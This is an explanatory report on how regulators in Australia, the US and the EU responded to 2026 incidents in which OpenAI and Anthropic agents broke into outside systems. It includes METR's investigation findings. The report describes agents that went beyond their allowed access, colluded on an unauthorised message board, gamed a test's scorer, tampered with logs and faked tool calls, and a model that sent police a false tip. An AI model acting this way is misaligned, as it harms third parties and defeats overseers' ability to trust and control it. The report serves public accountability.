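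More followed in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites, and that one sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia. The ICO also sent enquiries to Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggests that such problems are not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Australia's hearing and review

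On 6 October, 12 days after the Medicare breach became public, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI about it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also gave evidence. The committee was already examining the effects of AI on Australia, including copyright and data centres, so the breach was probably a new subject for an existing inquiry. Australian parliamentary committees can call witnesses and publish their evidence, but they can't fine a company.

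Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie*, which draws on BBC reporting, he explained that nobody contacted ministers because staff had seen the break-in as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that this was inadequate, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its initial responses "fell short".

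OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and will notify victims before it fully understands an incident. As an example, Kwon said that the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the company knew at the time that parliament was about to question it.

Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government services and found none. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked this finding.

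On 12 October the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to Albanese. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, they recommended independent safety audits by experts with access to company systems, and a duty to report incidents by clear deadlines. They also wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, to get early access to new models from companies that train frontier models in Australia.

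The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, and in November it accepted all the recommendations. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models immediately. The bill would also create a new regulator to evaluate models independently, with the power to impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

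It had been planning legislation on frontier models before the breach and had hoped to introduce it by the end of 2026, so the breach seems to have affected the content of the bill more than the decision to legislate. Until the bill passes, companies can still choose whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

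The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is the clearest example of an agency whose inquiry may have started before its supposed cause. When the investigation became public on 30 September, the press linked it to the summer's incidents. But according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) dates the start only to "earlier this year", while *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) gives "this summer". An early summer start would fit all three accounts. The inquiry may still have begun after the attack, since OpenAI did not announce its role until ten days later.

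On 14 October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The agency can require documents and sworn testimony while it decides whether to sue, and can ask a federal court to enforce its demands if a company refuses to comply. The two subpoenas each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also reportedly intends to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to other companies later.

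The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which it has used against companies that failed to protect customers' data. An attack on Hugging Face during an internal test is not a very good fit for these powers, because the victim was another company and the agents were not on sale. The FTC would have an easier case if it found that a laboratory had told customers its agents were safer than its own records showed. This could explain why the agency asked for marketing materials.

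Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suggested in September that developers who instruct agents in cyber security tests should be liable for harm if the tests lead to hacks. He also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. As of early December, the FTC had announced no charges against either company over the incidents. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on the day of the subpoenas, but their lawsuit concerned harm to young users.

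### Questions from Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He asked 16 questions, including why the company had continued its tests after seeing what agents were doing, a decision he called "reckless". He wanted answers and documents by 1 October.

Hawley opened his inquiry explicitly in response to the Hugging Face attack. His letter relied on voluntary cooperation, although Senate committees can issue subpoenas if enough members agree. OpenAI told reporters that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The inquiry had produced no public result by early December.

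Members of the House of Representatives had earlier asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine considers the Senate inquiry a mild concession to public opinion and doubts how much a letter can achieve. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the partial answer supports that doubt.

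Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committees and their subpoena powers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hawley will then lose his chair. But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who pressed OpenAI over the House request, will be in the majority, and his colleagues could subpoena the missing logs.

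### The European Commission's requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One group of questions concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

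These requests were only loosely linked to the summer's incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers had just started, on a date fixed in 2024, and it would probably have used them soon anyway. The questions about training data had nothing to do with agents. However, Bloomberg reported that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about agents that had broken into outside systems, and whether any of the victims were in the EU.

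It is less clear than most reports suggest whether recipients had to answer the August requests. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but also explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request. The company does risk a fine if it answers and misleads the Commission. Any obligation to answer presumably depended on the legal basis cited in the letter.

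The Commission's public language was much stronger than its action. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews described the AI Office as investigating both companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but the Commission had opened no formal proceedings.

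Bloomberg's sources said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a breach.

### Would the companies have had to report?

California, New York and the EU require frontier developers to report certain incidents. Compute thresholds and, for some duties, revenue thresholds determine which firms are covered. Legislators had firms like OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

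| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Time limit | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cyber security breach and 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents |
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Largely as in California | Serious harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights |

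New York's law covers none of the incidents, because it was not yet in force.

California's law probably would not have covered the Medicare break-in either. Nobody died or was hurt, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived it. If the law had applied, the company would have had until 27 August to report an incident it had recorded on 12 August. But it would have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, and none of the three laws would have required it to tell Services Australia. The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July also seem to fall outside California's law, since nothing published about them suggests injury or deception.

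The Hugging Face incident is a closer case. California's law covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents faked some records of their own commands. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a benchmark doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

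The 15-day reporting deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it identified its agents as the probable attackers, the deadline was 4 August. If the signs it missed in earlier weeks amounted to discovery, the deadline had passed before the attack was over. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

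In the EU, the main difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents were running inside OpenAI's own test environment. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested a way round the exemption, since the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) links to the outlet's own report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. A cautious company would do this even if it thought it didn't have to, so the notice doesn't settle the legal question.

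The laws therefore arguably cover one of these incidents, but the others are either doubtful cases or not covered. Legislators wrote the laws with mass casualties in mind, and a break-in at a government website that exposes no patient records is far less serious. Australia's proposal to make companies report all cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour would have covered the Medicare case, although a regulator might have to read many reports of minor incidents.

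### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their findings appeared in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI.

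The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but described the faking as small in scale.

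The outside work also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July, based on Hugging Face's analysis, that the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to understand how the scoring system worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

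OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the message boards had existed since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. METR did not review how OpenAI had handled the incident, and could not say when the company first knew what its agents were doing. It also could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, a gap that Hawley stressed in his letter.

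The investigators stated that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Hawley complained that the company had removed many important details about the main model. Both could be true, since Hawley wanted to know more than the investigators had set out to establish. Casar wrote to Altman that "six days of supervised access is not public release" and pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

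Much of what outsiders know about the missed warnings and the other services the agents entered comes from OpenAI's report. The company was fairly candid about its own failures, but it chose what to include. The Medicare case has had no comparable outside study of the agent's behaviour. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal, but OpenAI's review remains the main evidence that the agent did not reach patient records.

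METR has since proposed fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should then trace the behaviour to its cause, such as a training run that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to give the public basic facts sooner.

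Such investigators would need deep access, and at present a company can refuse it or limit it to a single week in July. An authority with compulsory powers doesn't need the company's permission. The FTC can ask OpenAI's executives under oath when they first knew about the message boards, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Neither is publicly known to have done so yet.
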